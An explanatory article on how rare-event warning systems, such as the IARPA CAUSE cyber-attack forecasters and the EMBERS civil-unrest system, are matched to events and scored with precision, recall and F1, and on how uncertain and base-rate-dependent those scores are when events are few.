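# Scoring rare-event warnings with precision, recall and F1 when there are few events

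## How a warning is matched to an event and scored

A warning system for rare events forecasts that a certain kind of event will happen at a stated time and place, such as a tornado in one county this afternoon, a protest in a city next Tuesday, or a malicious email at a particular company on the 14th. Evaluators compare its warnings with a record of what happened, often month by month, and summarize the comparison in three numbers: precision, recall and F1. These measures come from the study of document search, where a test may involve thousands of documents, but a company may have only four cyberattacks in a month. Two problems arise from the way evaluators count. With so few events, the scores are noisy, because a single lucky match changes them a lot. F1 also shifts with the number of events even when the system's skill stays the same, which is easy to confuse with noise.

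### Four outcomes

A *warning* here is a forecast that a stated kind of event will happen at a stated time and place. A *ground-truth event* is an event in the official record that evaluators score warnings against. The record can miss real events. *Mining user interaction patterns in the darkweb to predict enterprise cyber incidents* (Sarkar, Almukaynizi and colleagues, 2019) used one company's list of malicious attempts, which came from antivirus and intrusion-detection products. A warning of an attack that those products missed would count as wrong even if the attack happened as forecast.

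When the evaluator pairs a warning with an event, the pair is a *hit*. A warning with no matching event is a *false alarm*, and an event with no matching warning is a *miss*. A *correct rejection* is an occasion, such as a day, with neither a warning nor an event.

The *base rate* is the share of occasions, such as days, on which an event happens. Four event days in a thirty-day month give a base rate of 0.13. A *baseline* is a simple comparison system, usually one that issues warnings at the past rate of events and uses no other information. A system built on hacker forum posts has to beat a baseline before anyone can conclude that the posts help predict events.

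### Pairing warnings with events

Evaluators first pair each warning with events of the same type and the same target or place, so a warning of malware at one company cannot match a malicious email at another. The dates of the warning and the event must also be close together, and the largest gap allowed is called the *matching window*.

One warning may be eligible for two events, so eligibility alone does not determine the score. Suppose an invented month of thirty days has events on days 10, 12, 20 and 27 and warnings for days 3, 11, 13, 18 and 24. With a window of one day either side, the warning for day 11 is eligible for the events on days 10 and 12. If it could count for both, a single warning in a busy week could score several hits. If several warnings could count for one event, a team could issue many warnings for the days around a likely attack and have them all counted as correct.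 Evaluators therefore pair warnings and events one to one, so once a warning is matched to an event, neither can be matched again.

The number of hits now depends on which event each warning is paired with. Suppose the evaluator goes through the warnings in turn and pairs the warning for day 11 with the event on day 12. The warning for day 13 then has no event left, since the event on day 12 was its only eligible match, and the month ends with one hit. If the evaluator instead pairs the warning for day 11 with the event on day 10, the warning for day 13 can be paired with the event on day 12, and the month ends with two hits.

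The Hungarian algorithm, which Harold Kuhn published in 1955, removes this dependence on order. The evaluator makes a table with a row for each warning and a column for each event, and fills each cell with the value of that pairing, or zero if the pair is ineligible. The algorithm finds the set of cells, no two in the same row or column, that has the largest total. It turns the values into costs and subtracts constants from whole rows and columns until there is a complete assignment made up only of zero-cost cells. This avoids trying every assignment, of which there are 120 for five warnings and five events. Each subtraction changes the total of every complete assignment by the same amount, so the best one stays the best.

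Goyal, Hossain and colleagues (2018) scored their warnings in this way in *Discovering Signals from Web Sources to Predict Cyber Attacks*. Almukaynizi, Marin and colleagues (2018) did the same in *DARKMENTION*, adding dummy rows or columns to make the table square and discarding the dummy pairs afterwards. Goyal and colleagues filled the cells with a quality score for each eligible pair, while Almukaynizi and colleagues used the lead time between warning and event.

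That choice can change the number of hits, because the assignment with the largest total may not contain the most pairs. If pairing day 11 with day 12 is worth 3.9, and pairing 11 with 10 and 13 with 12 is worth 1.9 each, the algorithm returns one hit worth 3.9 instead of two hits worth 3.8 together. The invented calendar assumes that every eligible pair has the same value, so the assignment with the largest total also has the most hits.

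Widening the window a day at a time changes the outcome as follows.

| Window, days either side | Newly eligible pairs (warning day, event day) | Hits | False alarms | Misses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | none | 0 | 5 | 4 |
| 1 | 11 and 10; 11 and 12; 13 and 12 | 2 | 3 | 2 |
| 2 | 18 and 20 | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| 3 | 13 and 10; 24 and 27 | 4 | 1 | 0 |

The same five warnings match none of the events under the same-day rule but all of them under the three-day rule. Almukaynizi and colleagues used the same-day rule, while other teams scoring the same kinds of attack allowed a gap of 21 to 39 hours, depending on the type. Scores from the two sets of papers are not comparable, even for the same company and month.

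### Precision, recall and F1

*Precision* is the number of hits divided by the number of warnings issued. *Recall* is the number of hits divided by the number of ground-truth events. With the one-day window the calendar has 5 warnings, 4 events and 2 hits, so precision is 2/5 = 0.40 and recall is 2/4 = 0.50. Either measure alone is easy to raise. Issuing a warning for every day of the month brings recall close to one but lowers precision sharply, while issuing only one safe warning can give high precision and low recall.

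F1 combines them as their harmonic mean, which is the reciprocal of the average of the reciprocals:

- 1/precision = warnings / hits, and 1/recall = events / hits
- the average of the two = (warnings + events) / (2 × hits)
- F1 = 2 × hits / (warnings + events)

For the calendar, this gives an F1 score of 4/9 = 0.44 with a one-day window. The score is 0 with a zero-day window, 0.67 with two days and 0.89 with three.

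A real case falls in the middle of that range. *Predicting Cyber Events by Leveraging Hacker Sentiment* (Deb, Lerman and Ferrara, 2018) lists a July 2017 baseline with 4 events, 5 warnings, precision 0.40, recall 0.50 and F1 0.44, so it had two hits.

Goyal and colleagues call F1 the geometric mean of precision and recall, but the formula they print is the harmonic mean. The two means are close when precision and recall are 0.40 and 0.50 (0.447 geometric, 0.444 harmonic). They differ much more when precision is 0.02 and recall is 1.00, which is roughly what a system gets by issuing fifty warnings for one event. The geometric mean is then 0.14, while F1 is 0.04.

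Precision is undefined (zero divided by zero) when a system issues no warnings, and Deb and colleagues enter it as 0.00. Recall is undefined in a month with no events, and F1 is then zero whether the system issues one false alarm or a hundred.

These formulas do not use correct rejections, which is a practical advantage because for most warning systems nobody can say how many there were. The invented month has 21 occasions with neither a warning nor an event when counted by the day and 711 when counted by the hour, and dividing it further by office or computer would give many more. F1 is 0.44 in every case. The disadvantage is that the system gets no credit for quiet days on which it correctly gave no warning. Plain accuracy, the share of all occasions on which the forecast was right, has no fixed value until someone decides what an occasion is. The base rate also depends on that choice,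 since four events are 13 per cent of days but about half a per cent of hours.

### The CAUSE programme

In the late 2010s, the Intelligence Advanced Research Projects Activity (IARPA), which funds research for the US intelligence agencies, ran a programme to forecast cyber-attacks from signals outside the target's own network, such as social media and hacker forums. The programme's monthly scores are available in enough detail for anyone to recalculate them. IARPA's archived programme page, *Cyber-attack Automated Unconventional Sensor Environment (CAUSE)*, lists four prime contractors: BAE Systems, Charles River Analytics, Leidos and the University of Southern California.

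The slides from IARPA's *Cyber-attack Automated Unconventional Sensor Environment (CAUSE) Proposers’ Day* (2015) set out the plan. Each warning was to include a time stamp, a probability and the details of the attack, and no human was to write or filter warnings before delivery. The milestones for recall rose from 0.5 in the first phase to 0.8 in the third. Over the same phases, the maximum false discovery rate (false warnings divided by all warnings, or one minus precision) fell from 0.5 to 0.1. Meeting both final targets would give an F1 of about 0.85. F1 was not a milestone, though the research teams later ranked their systems by it. The plan also included a separate score for the probabilities.

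The record covers three attack types. *Endpoint malware* means that security software found malicious software on a user's device. *Malicious email* means that the company received an email with a harmful attachment or link. *Malicious destination* means that a user visited a harmful web address. For each type, Goyal and colleagues and Deb and colleagues give the same matching window around the event:

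| Attack type | Window in days | In hours |
|---|---|---|
| Endpoint malware | 0.875 | 21 |
| Malicious email | 1.375 | 33 |
| Malicious destination | 1.625 | 39 |

The phrase "within 1.625 days" suggests that the window runs in both directions, in which case it covers 78 hours around each malicious-destination event. A warning at a random moment in a thirty-day month would then have about an 11 per cent chance of falling inside a given event's window. For endpoint malware, the chance would be about 6 per cent.

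The companies are anonymous. Deb and colleagues describe two defence firms, Organisations A and B. Almukaynizi and colleagues describe a defence firm code-named Armstrong and a financial firm code-named Dexter. They add that the programme would supply no more data on Dexter, so Deb and colleagues' second defence firm may have replaced it.

The teams received the ground truth in batches. IARPA (2015) told a bidder that its evaluation team would add each month's attacks and deliver a draft about two weeks after the month ended. Almukaynizi and colleagues recall deliveries "once every few months". On either schedule, the teams and their baselines often had to forecast without data on the latest attacks.

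The word "draft" may also explain a small discrepancy. For July, August and September 2017, Almukaynizi and colleagues count 4, 9 and 3 malicious-destination events at Armstrong, while Deb and colleagues count 4, 10 and 4 at Organisation A. The counts for the other attack types are also close, so Armstrong and Organisation A are probably the same firm. One event more or less would barely change recall over a long list, but in September a system with one hit would have a recall of 1/3 on the first count and 1/4 on the second.

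All the lists were short. The data Sarkar and colleagues had from Armstrong covered 17 months and contained 26 malicious-destination events (about 1.5 a month), 119 cases of endpoint malware (about 7 a month) and 135 malicious emails (about 8 a month).

Teams used different baselines. Goyal and colleagues averaged the number of past events per unit of time and drew the forecast count from a Poisson distribution with that average, the standard model for independent events at a steady rate. Deb and colleagues describe their baseline as a time-series model that used only the history of attacks. They also used a second, the "daywise baserate", which gave each day of the week its own rate. Almukaynizi and colleagues chose the number of warnings for each day at random, in proportion to how often that number of attacks had occurred in the past, and averaged the scores of 100 such runs. Averaging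 removes most of the chance variation from the baseline's score, but not from the score of the system being tested, which ran only once on each month.

### EMBERS: the same measures on hundreds of events

IARPA had used much of this scoring scheme before, on a problem with far more events. A team led from Virginia Tech built a system called EMBERS under IARPA's Open Source Indicators programme, and in November 2012 it began issuing forecasts of civil unrest in ten Latin American countries. Ramakrishnan, Butler and colleagues report in *‘Beating the News’ with EMBERS* that the system produced about 40 warnings a day. Analysts at the MITRE Corporation, who were independent of the team, used newspapers to compile a monthly list of protests, called the Gold Standard Report, and scored the warnings against it.

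A warning could match a protest if it came before the first news report of the protest, both concerned the same country, and the forecast date was within seven days of the true date. A stricter version also required the forecast and actual locations to be within 300 kilometres of each other. Each eligible pair received a quality score from 0 to 4, with up to one point each for date, place, type of protest and the group protesting. Warnings were then matched one-to-one with protests to maximise the total quality score for the month. Unmatched warnings from the previous month were included, so that a warning near the end of one month could still match a protest early in the next.

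An example in *EMBERS at 4 years*, by Muthiah, Butler and colleagues, shows how much a forecast could differ from the event it was matched to. On 3 March 2013 the system forecast that people in education would protest over jobs and wages in the Brazilian city of Curitiba on 10 March. The matching event on the list was a protest over housing, also by people in education, on 8 March in Matinhos, some 85 kilometres away. The pair scored 3.09 out of 4. For precision and recall, such a pair counts as one hit, the same as a perfect forecast.

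Ramakrishnan and colleagues report a precision of 0.69 and a recall of 0.82 across the ten countries. Muthiah and colleagues report that after 36 months precision was 0.87 and recall 0.79, against targets of 0.80 for both. With a window of seven days and protests somewhere in the country most weeks, some of those hits must have been luck. Muthiah and colleagues describe "hundreds of events every month", which makes the scores steadier but does not correct for lucky hits. One more hit raises recall by 0.0025 in a month with 400 protests, but by 0.25 in a month with four malicious destinations.

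## How uncertain a monthly score is when it rests on a few events

In a month with four events, recall can take only five values: 0, 0.25, 0.50, 0.75 and 1. The July 2017 baseline that Deb and colleagues list for malicious destinations had 4 events, 5 warnings and 2 hits. If one of its three false alarms had fallen inside the window of a missed event, recall would have risen from 0.50 to 0.75, precision from 0.40 to 0.60, and F1 from 0.44 to 0.67. If the numbers of warnings and events stay the same, one more hit raises F1 by 2 / (warnings + events), which is 0.22 for this baseline.

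An F1 score of 0.44 from seven outcomes (two hits, three false alarms and two misses) could come from a good system in an unlucky month or a poor one in a lucky month. A *confidence interval* gives a range of true values consistent with the result. For recall, the true value is the share of events the system would hit in the long run if conditions stayed the same. A 95% interval calculated each month should contain the true value in about 95 of every 100 months.

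### Recall and precision as proportions

The simplest model treats each event as a trial that the system either hits or misses. If every event has the same chance of a hit, and one result does not affect another, the number of hits follows a binomial distribution, like the number of heads in a series of coin tosses. Recall is the number of hits divided by the number of events. Precision can be modeled the same way, as the proportion of warnings that are correct, with each warning as a trial.

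The binomial model fits less well when warnings and events are paired one to one, because a system cannot hit more events than it has warnings. One of the systems that Deb and colleagues compared issued 4 warnings in November 2017, when there were 50 events. Its recall could not exceed 0.08, but the binomial model allows any number of hits up to 50. The model is more reasonable when warnings and events are similar in number.

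The *exact interval*, published by Clopper and Pearson in 1934, is one of three methods for turning a count of hits into an interval for true recall. It runs from the lowest true recall that could plausibly produce at least the observed number of hits to the highest that could plausibly produce no more than that number. For two hits in four events, the interval is 0.068 to 0.932. If true recall is r, the chance of two or more hits is 6r² − 8r³ + 3r⁴, which equals 2.5 per cent when r is 0.068. The chance of two or fewer hits is 2.5 per cent when r is 0.932.

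Wilson's interval, from 1927, uses the bell curve as an approximation. It contains every r within 1.96 standard errors of the observed recall, with the standard error for n events calculated from r itself as √(r(1 − r)/n). With four events and r = 0.15, the standard error is 0.179. Multiplying by 1.96 gives 0.35, which is the distance from 0.15 to the observed recall of 0.50, so 0.15 is the lower end of the interval.

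The more familiar textbook formula calculates the standard error from the observed recall instead. It fails when a system hits none or all of the events, because the standard error is then zero and the interval has no width. A system that missed all four events would appear to have a true recall of exactly zero, whereas the exact interval runs from 0 to 0.60.

The Bayesian method starts from a *prior*, which gives how likely each possible value of recall was before the month began. A common prior treats all values from 0 to 1 as equally likely. With that prior, the probabilities after the month follow a beta distribution with parameters 1 + hits and 1 + misses, and the interval is the middle 95 per cent of that distribution. Given the prior, there is a 95 per cent probability that the true recall lies inside the interval. Exact and Wilson intervals can't be read this way, because their 95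 per cent describes how often the method's intervals contain the true recall over many months.

For an observed recall of one half, the three methods give these 95% intervals:

| Events | Hits | Exact | Wilson | Bayesian beta |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 2 | 0.07 to 0.93 | 0.15 to 0.85 | 0.15 to 0.85 |
| 10 | 5 | 0.19 to 0.81 | 0.24 to 0.76 | 0.23 to 0.77 |
| 40 | 20 | 0.34 to 0.66 | 0.35 to 0.65 | 0.35 to 0.65 |
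| 100 | 50 | 0.40 to 0.60 | 0.40 to 0.60 | 0.40 to 0.60 |

The choice of method for calculating the uncertainty interval matters with four events but hardly at all with a hundred. Halving the interval's width takes roughly four times as many events.

The exact interval is wide because it guarantees at least 95 per cent coverage whatever the true recall is. With four events, it contains 0.5 for every possible result, and even four hits out of four give an interval of 0.40 to 1. Wilson's interval excludes 0.5 after four hits or none. A system with a true recall of 0.5 gets one of those two results in an eighth of months with four events, so Wilson's interval contains that system's true recall only 87.5 per cent of the time.

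Wilson's method does better than that when averaged over many possible true values. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, simulated 80,000 tests of 3, 10, 30 or 100 questions, with true success rates spread evenly between 0 and 1. The Wilson and Bayesian intervals contained the true rate about as often as they should. The textbook intervals did so too rarely. Even with 100 questions, the nominal 95% intervals contained the true rate only 92.5% of the time.

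Precision is uncertain in the same way. The July baseline's two hits from five warnings give an exact interval of 0.05 to 0.85. The interval is widest when a month has only one event, as in January 2018 for endpoint malware at Deb and colleagues' Organisation A. Several systems had a recall of 1.00 that month, but the exact interval for one hit out of one runs from 0.025 to 1.

### An interval for F1

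Putting the lower ends of the precision and recall intervals into the F1 formula, then the upper ends, gives a range with no known coverage, because the calculation ignores how precision and recall vary together. Both have hits in the numerator, so a lucky match raises both. For the July baseline, this range is 0.06 to 0.89.

*Pointwise sampling uncertainties on the Precision-Recall curve* (Urlus, Baak and colleagues, 2023) gives an approximate formula for this shared variation. It simplifies to a correlation of √((1 − precision)(1 − recall)), which is 0.55 for the July baseline. The correlation falls toward zero as either measure approaches one.

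They also draw a joint 95% region for the two measures, using a theorem that Samuel Wilks published in 1938. For each pair of true precision and recall values, they divide the probability of the observed counts under the best-fitting pair by their probability under that pair. Twice the logarithm of this ratio measures how badly the pair fits, and the region contains the pairs that score below 5.99. For the July baseline, the pair with precision and recall both at 0.8 scores 4.4 and is inside the region. The pair with precision 0.8 and recall 0.1 scores 17 and is outside, although each value lies inside its own exact interval. A system with those values would miss 36 events for every false alarm, whereas the baseline had three false alarms and two misses.

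F1 can also be calculated from a single proportion. *Confidence Intervals for the F1 Score* (Lam, Gopal and Qian, 2023) uses hits divided by the total of hits, false alarms and misses, which it calls F*. Since F1 = 2F* / (1 + F*), F1 always rises with F*, so an evaluator can compute an exact or Wilson interval for F* and convert its two ends to F1. The July baseline has an F* of 2/7, with an exact interval of 0.037 to 0.710, which converts to 0.07 to 0.83 for F1.

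Goutte and Gaussier's 2005 method, which Lam and colleagues cite, gives a distribution for F1 instead of a single number. The analyst treats the counts of hits, false alarms, misses and correct rejections as random draws from four categories with unknown shares. The prior for the shares is a Dirichlet distribution, which extends the beta distribution to more than two categories. In the version that Bowyer and colleagues recommend, the analyst adds one to each count, draws many sets of plausible shares, and calculates F1 from each set. The interval is the middle 95 per cent of these F1 values. Under this prior, the number of correct rejections does not affect the interval.

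For the July baseline the interval is 0.14 to 0.75, and the probability that the true F1 exceeds 0.5 is 38 per cent. Because the counts are so small, the prior has some influence on the interval. Adding two to each count instead of one narrows it to 0.18 to 0.73.

A *bootstrap* is another common method, and it needs no formula for the distribution of F1. It draws seven outcomes at random from the seven observed, putting each back before the next draw, so some can appear more than once and others not at all. It calculates F1 for this artificial month, repeats the process thousands of times, and takes the middle 95 per cent of the scores as the interval. With so few outcomes, the artificial months are a poor guide to what else could have happened. If the real month had no hits, no artificial month can have any, and the interval is zero to zero.

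October 2017 is such a month in Deb and colleagues' results. The day-of-the-week baseline issued five warnings for malicious destinations, missed both events, and got an F1 of zero. October has seven outcomes, as July does, so the two months can be compared directly.

| Method | July: 2 hits, 3 false alarms, 2 misses | October: 0 hits, 5 false alarms, 2 misses |
|---|---|---|
| Exact, converted from F* | 0.07 to 0.83 | 0 to 0.58 |
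| Wilson, converted from F* | 0.15 to 0.78 | 0 to 0.52 |
| Bayesian, adding one to each count | 0.14 to 0.75 | 0.01 to 0.50 |
| Bootstrap | 0 to 0.73 | 0 to 0 |

Even in July, about 9 per cent of the artificial months have no hits, so the lower end of the bootstrap interval is zero. A system that has already scored two hits cannot have a true F1 of exactly zero. Bowyer and colleagues found that, in small samples, bootstrap intervals for F1 contained the true value less often than intended, while the Bayesian intervals came close to the intended rate.

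Lam and colleagues compared the formula-based methods by simulating a million data sets for each of 18 combinations of sample size, prevalence, precision and recall. In small samples, the exact intervals contained the true F1 more often than intended, the textbook intervals much less often than intended, and the Wilson intervals about as often as intended. Their smallest samples had 25 items, so a month with seven outcomes is outside the range they tested. The methods give more similar results with more data. In a text-classification example with 77 hits, 44 false alarms and 10 misses, F1 was 0.74, with an exact interval of 0.665 to 0.805 and a Wilson interval of 0.669 to 0.801.

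The width of these intervals affects how much anyone can read into a change from month to month. The baseline for malicious destinations went from an F1 of 0.44 in July to 0.75 in August, when it issued six warnings, all of them hits, for ten events. The exact interval for August is 0.42 to 0.94. A constant true F1 of 0.6 sits comfortably inside both months' intervals, so the rise is no evidence that the baseline improved. (Whether one system is better than another is a separate question, which overlapping intervals do not settle.)

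### A simulation: number of events or event rate?

Unstable scores for rare events may come from the rarity itself or from the small number of events that usually comes with it. *Behavior of prediction performance metrics with rare events* (Minus, Coley and colleagues, 2025) separated the two by simulation. The simulation started from records of about 3.1 million mental health visits, one per patient, with 149 facts about each patient, such as diagnoses and medication. The event to predict was a suicide attempt within 90 days, which followed 0.92 per cent of the visits.

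For each simulated data set, the researchers drew real patients at random and used a statistical model to generate which of them would attempt suicide. This preserved the relationships among the 149 facts and let the researchers set the event rate. They used rates of 0.46, 0.92 and 1.84 per cent and data sets of 5,000 to a million visits. They then fitted three kinds of prediction model and estimated their scores by cross-validation, which tests a model on each tenth of the data after fitting it to the other nine tenths. They calculated the true scores on a separate set of 1.6 million visits. They repeated each combination 2,500 times and measured how much the estimates varied.

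Doubling the event rate and halving the number of visits leaves the expected number of events unchanged. If rarity caused the instability, scores should be steadier at the higher rate. The next table shows sensitivity, the medical name for recall, when the model flags roughly the riskiest tenth of visits. The model is ridge regression, a form of logistic regression that shrinks its coefficients to reduce the influence of chance patterns. The last column shows the width given by the simple binomial formula for the same number of events and the true sensitivity.

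| Events | Visits | Event rate | Width of 95% interval in the simulation | Width from binomial formula |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 23 | 5,000 | 0.46% | 0.43 | 0.41 |
| 46 | 10,000 | 0.46% | 0.29 | 0.29 |
| 46 | 5,000 | 0.92% | 0.30 | 0.29 |
| 92 | 10,000 | 0.92% | 0.21 | 0.20 |
| 92 | 5,000 | 1.84% | 0.21 | 0.20 |
| 460 | 100,000 | 0.46% | 0.09 | 0.09 |
| 460 | 50,000 | 0.92% | 0.09 | 0.09 |
| 4,591 | 1,000,000 | 0.46% | 0.03 | 0.03 |

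Rows with equal numbers of events have nearly equal widths, whatever the event rate. At a constant rate of 0.46 per cent, the width falls from 0.43 to 0.03 as the number of events grows. Minus and colleagues conclude that the number of events determines how sensitivity behaves. The close match with the binomial formula also supports treating recall as a proportion over events, at least when the events are separate patients. For four events and a recall of one half, the same formula gives a width of 0.98, almost the whole scale. The smallest case in the simulation has 23 events, more than five times as many as that July.

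Ordinary logistic regression did much worse with 23 events. Its interval was 1.13 wide, more than the whole range from 0 to 1. The model had 149 predictors and only those 23 events to learn from, so its predictions changed greatly between data sets. That instability comes from training and adds to the noise from scoring on few events.

The paper's headline figure of about 1,000 events is the point at which bias in the area under the ROC curve became negligible. This area is the probability that a randomly chosen event has a higher predicted risk than a randomly chosen non-event. The figure is not a minimum for reporting recall, for which the acceptable interval width depends on the decision. For precision and F1, Minus and colleagues found that the event rate mattered as well as the number of events. Both scores depend on the rate even in large samples. With the number of visits held fixed,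 the estimates also tended to be more biased at lower rates, and their intervals had worse coverage. Both problems shrank as the number of events grew, whatever the rate.

### Does a complete record have sampling error?

One could object that these intervals make no sense here, because the evaluators scored every warning against every event in the official record for the month. Sampling error arises when someone observes part of a population and estimates the rest. The system hit two of the four events, so its recall was 0.50, and on this view there is no unknown value for an interval of 0.07 to 0.93 to estimate.

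A monthly score needs no interval if it is only meant to describe that month. For example, a contract might promise payment for any month in which recall reaches 0.5, and two hits out of four events would be enough.

But people rarely want a monthly score only to describe that month. A research team wants to know whether hacker forums help to predict attacks, and a company wants to know whether to rely on the warnings next month. Both questions are about months outside the record, so even a month with complete records is a small sample of what the system can do. Lam and colleagues treat test sets in general the same way, assuming that test data and future data come from one distribution. Zhang, Wang and Zhao (2015) point out in *Estimating the uncertainty of average F1 scores* that F1 scores alone do not show how reliably they predict performance on unseen data.

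IARPA's CAUSE programme set a recall target of 0.5 for its first phase and 0.8 for its third. In months with four events, a system with a true recall of 0.8 would hit two or fewer 18 per cent of the time. A system with a true recall of only 0.3 would hit at least two 35 per cent of the time, and so reach the first target. A month's record shows whether the system reached 0.5 that month, but it is weak evidence of whether the system's true recall is nearer 0.3 or 0.8.

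The intervals do have a real weakness, because they assume that future months will resemble the one scored. Deb and colleagues thought that some of their forum signals did worse on malicious email late in 2017 because key forums had gone offline. An interval computed from July's hits doesn't account for such changes. It is therefore too narrow as a guide to future performance, so ignoring it is even harder to justify.

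### Events that come in clusters

The binomial model also assumes that each event is an independent test of the system, but attacks are often related. One campaign may send a company a dozen malicious emails in two days, and a system may catch most of them or miss them all, depending on whether it detects the campaign.

Deb and colleagues' monthly counts of malicious emails at Organisation B from July 2017 to January 2018 were 24, 57, 179, 71, 426, 51 and 10, an average of 117. If the emails had arrived independently at a steady rate, the monthly counts would rarely differ from that average by more than about 20. Campaigns or changes in how the company detected or recorded emails could explain the surges.

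Survey statisticians adjust for clusters by dividing the number of observations by 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the size of each cluster and ρ is the correlation between results within a cluster. Suppose a month has 40 emails in ten campaigns of four, and the system hits half of them. If it always hits or misses a whole campaign, ρ is 1 and the 40 emails carry as much information as ten independent emails. The exact interval for recall then widens from 0.34–0.66 to 0.19–0.81. If ρ is 0.5, they carry as much information as 16 independent emails, and the interval is 0.25–0.75.

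Warnings cluster too. In the system that Almukaynizi and colleagues built, a single rule could forecast several attacks of one type on one day and issue a warning for each. If the rule was wrong, all of those warnings were false alarms. In their test, the system issued at most 45 warnings for any attack type in a month. Because of this clustering, those 45 warnings may provide far fewer independent tests of its precision.

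Correcting for clusters is hard with little data. Bowyer and colleagues simulated exams with several questions about each passage of text, where a model that answers one question correctly tends to answer others about the same passage correctly. Intervals that ignored the grouping were too narrow, and in small samples the standard correction for clusters also failed. Only a Bayesian model that gave each passage its own success rate came close to the intended coverage. With one or two campaigns in a month, though, there is almost no data for estimating the correlation, so the interval from such a model depends heavily on the prior.

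### Errors in the record

None of these intervals allows for mistakes in the list of events. The full set of counts for Armstrong and Organisation A, which are probably the same firm, shows how far two versions of a record can differ over July to September 2017:

| Attack type | Armstrong: July, August, September | Organisation A: July, August, September |
|---|---|---|
| Malicious email | 24, 11, 13 | 26, 11, 15 |
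| Malicious destination | 4, 9, 3 | 4, 10, 4 |
| Endpoint malware | 14, 18, 17 | 15, 19, 18 |

Seven of the nine counts differ by one or two events. Organisation A has the higher number in all seven, which is what we would expect if Deb and colleagues had a later, fuller version.

For malicious destinations in September, several of Deb and colleagues' forum signals issued 15 warnings and hit three of the four events, for a recall of 0.75 and an F1 of 0.32. If they missed the event that is absent from the shorter list, recall on that list would be 1.00 and F1 0.33. If they hit it with a warning that matched no other event, recall would be 0.67 and F1 0.22. Evaluators can check how much a month's score depends on any one event by rescoring the month with each event removed in turn.

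More data does not correct this kind of error. Suppose security software detects only 80 per cent of real attacks, regardless of whether there was a warning. Recall is then about right on average, because the system is as likely to have forecast an undetected attack as a detected one. Precision is too low, because warnings of undetected attacks count as false alarms. A system with a true precision of 0.50 would score about 0.40, however many months of data the evaluators added. If instead a warning prompts the security team to search harder, the record will contain a larger share of the attacks the system forecast than of those it missed, and recall will be too high.

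## How F1 changes with the number of events and warnings

A system with constant skill would get different F1 scores in busy and quiet periods, even if the event record were perfect and long enough to remove all noise. This is because precision depends on the base rate. When events are rarer, the system has fewer chances of a hit and more quiet days on which to raise a false alarm, so a larger share of its warnings are wrong.

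### Precision from the base rate

When evaluators score by the day, three numbers determine long-run precision. They are the base rate b, the detection rate d (the share of event days with a warning, which is recall) and the false-alarm rate f (the share of quiet days with a warning). The false-alarm rate is not the same as the false discovery rate in IARPA's targets. As shares of all days:

- hits = d × b
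- false alarms = f × (1 − b)
- precision = db / (db + f(1 − b))
- F1 = 2db / (db + f(1 − b) + b)

Suppose a system detects 60 per cent of event days and warns on 5 per cent of quiet days. In 1,000 days with a base rate of 10 per cent, it detects 60 of the 100 event days and raises 45 false alarms on the other 900. Precision is 60/105 = 0.57 and F1 is 120/205 = 0.59. If the base rate falls to 2 per cent, it detects 12 of 20 event days and raises 49 false alarms, so precision falls to 0.20 and F1 to 0.30. The last column of the table gives the F1 of a system that warns every day.

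| Base rate | Precision | F1 | F1 of warning every day |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.92 | 0.73 | 0.67 |
| 20% | 0.75 | 0.67 | 0.33 |
| 10% | 0.57 | 0.59 | 0.18 |
| 5% | 0.39 | 0.47 | 0.10 |
| 2% | 0.20 | 0.30 | 0.04 |
| 1% | 0.11 | 0.18 | 0.02 |

The formula is simpler when written as odds. The number of hits per false alarm equals the odds of an event, b/(1 − b), multiplied by d/f. For this system, d/f is 12. Williams (2020), in *The Effect of Class Imbalance on Precision-Recall Curves*, uses this relationship to predict how precision at every level of recall changes with the ratio of events to non-events, and says that this seems not to be well known.

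Security researchers have known since at least 2000 that even a low false-alarm rate can make precision poor when events are rare. In *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*, Axelsson imagined a site with a million computer log records a day and two intrusions, each affecting ten records, which gives a base rate of 2 in 100,000. A detector that caught 70 per cent of intrusive records and raised false alarms on 1 in 100,000 of the others would have a precision of 58 per cent. With a false-alarm rate of 1 in 1,000, precision would be about 2 per cent even if the detector caught every intrusive record.

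It is debatable whether this dependence is a fault. An analyst who has to investigate every warning is worse off when four in five are false, so F1 should fall. But a lower score in a quiet month is not evidence that the system has got worse, although people often treat it as such.

The formula also assumes that d and f stay fixed as the base rate changes, but they may not. *Area under the ROC Curve has the most consistent evaluation* varied the base rate in 156 data sets while keeping sample size constant. F-scores moved in one direction with the base rate, as the formula predicts, but recall did too.

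### The highest F1 a month allows

Each hit uses up one warning and one event, so there can't be more hits than the smaller of the two counts. Putting that limit into the F1 formula gives a ceiling:

F1 ≤ 2 × min(warnings, events) / (warnings + events)

The highest possible F1 is 1 only when the numbers of warnings and events are equal. It falls to 0.67 when one number is twice the other and to 0.50 when one is three times the other. In September 2017, Deb and colleagues' forum signals gave 15 warnings for four events and scored 0.32. If those 15 warnings had also caught the one event they missed, the score would have risen only to 0.42. In August, the baseline gave six warnings for ten events and scored 0.75, the highest F1 possible with those numbers.

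The highest F1 a system can reach with a steady number of warnings therefore depends on the number of events. Organisation B's malicious emails averaged 117 a month but ranged from 10 to 426. A system that issued 117 warnings every month could have scored at most 0.79 in September, 0.43 in November and 0.16 in January. To score well on F1, a system has to forecast roughly how many events there will be as well as when they will happen.

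A change in the ceiling can also account for most of a change in precision. *A mechanism-guided simulation framework for synthetic tax-risk data* took one model's predictions about simulated firms and resampled the firms to raise the share of risky ones from 1 to 20 per cent. Among the fifth of firms that the model ranked riskiest, precision rose from 0.049 to 0.810. When the model flags 20 per cent of firms, precision cannot exceed 0.05 if 1 per cent of firms are risky, but it can reach 1 if 20 per cent are. The precision of 0.049 was therefore almost the highest possible.

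### Warning every day, and the best threshold for F1

With same-day matching and at most one event a day, a system that warns every day has a recall of 1 and a precision equal to the base rate b, so its F1 is 2b / (1 + b). It scores 0.24 in a thirty-day month with four event days and 0.50 in one with ten. The second score is well above the 0.30 that the example system gets at a base rate of 2 per cent. When both systems are scored at the same base rate, warning every day beats the example system once events happen on more than about 58 per cent of days.

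Warning every day also maximizes expected F1 for a system that has no information. Lipton, Elkan and Naryanaswamy (2014), in *Thresholding Classifiers to Maximize F1 Score*, derive this from a general rule about when to warn. Suppose a system gives each day a calibrated probability of an event, so that, for example, events happen on 20 per cent of the days given 20 per cent. If the system warns when the probability reaches some threshold, the threshold that maximizes F1 is half of the best F1 the system can attain.

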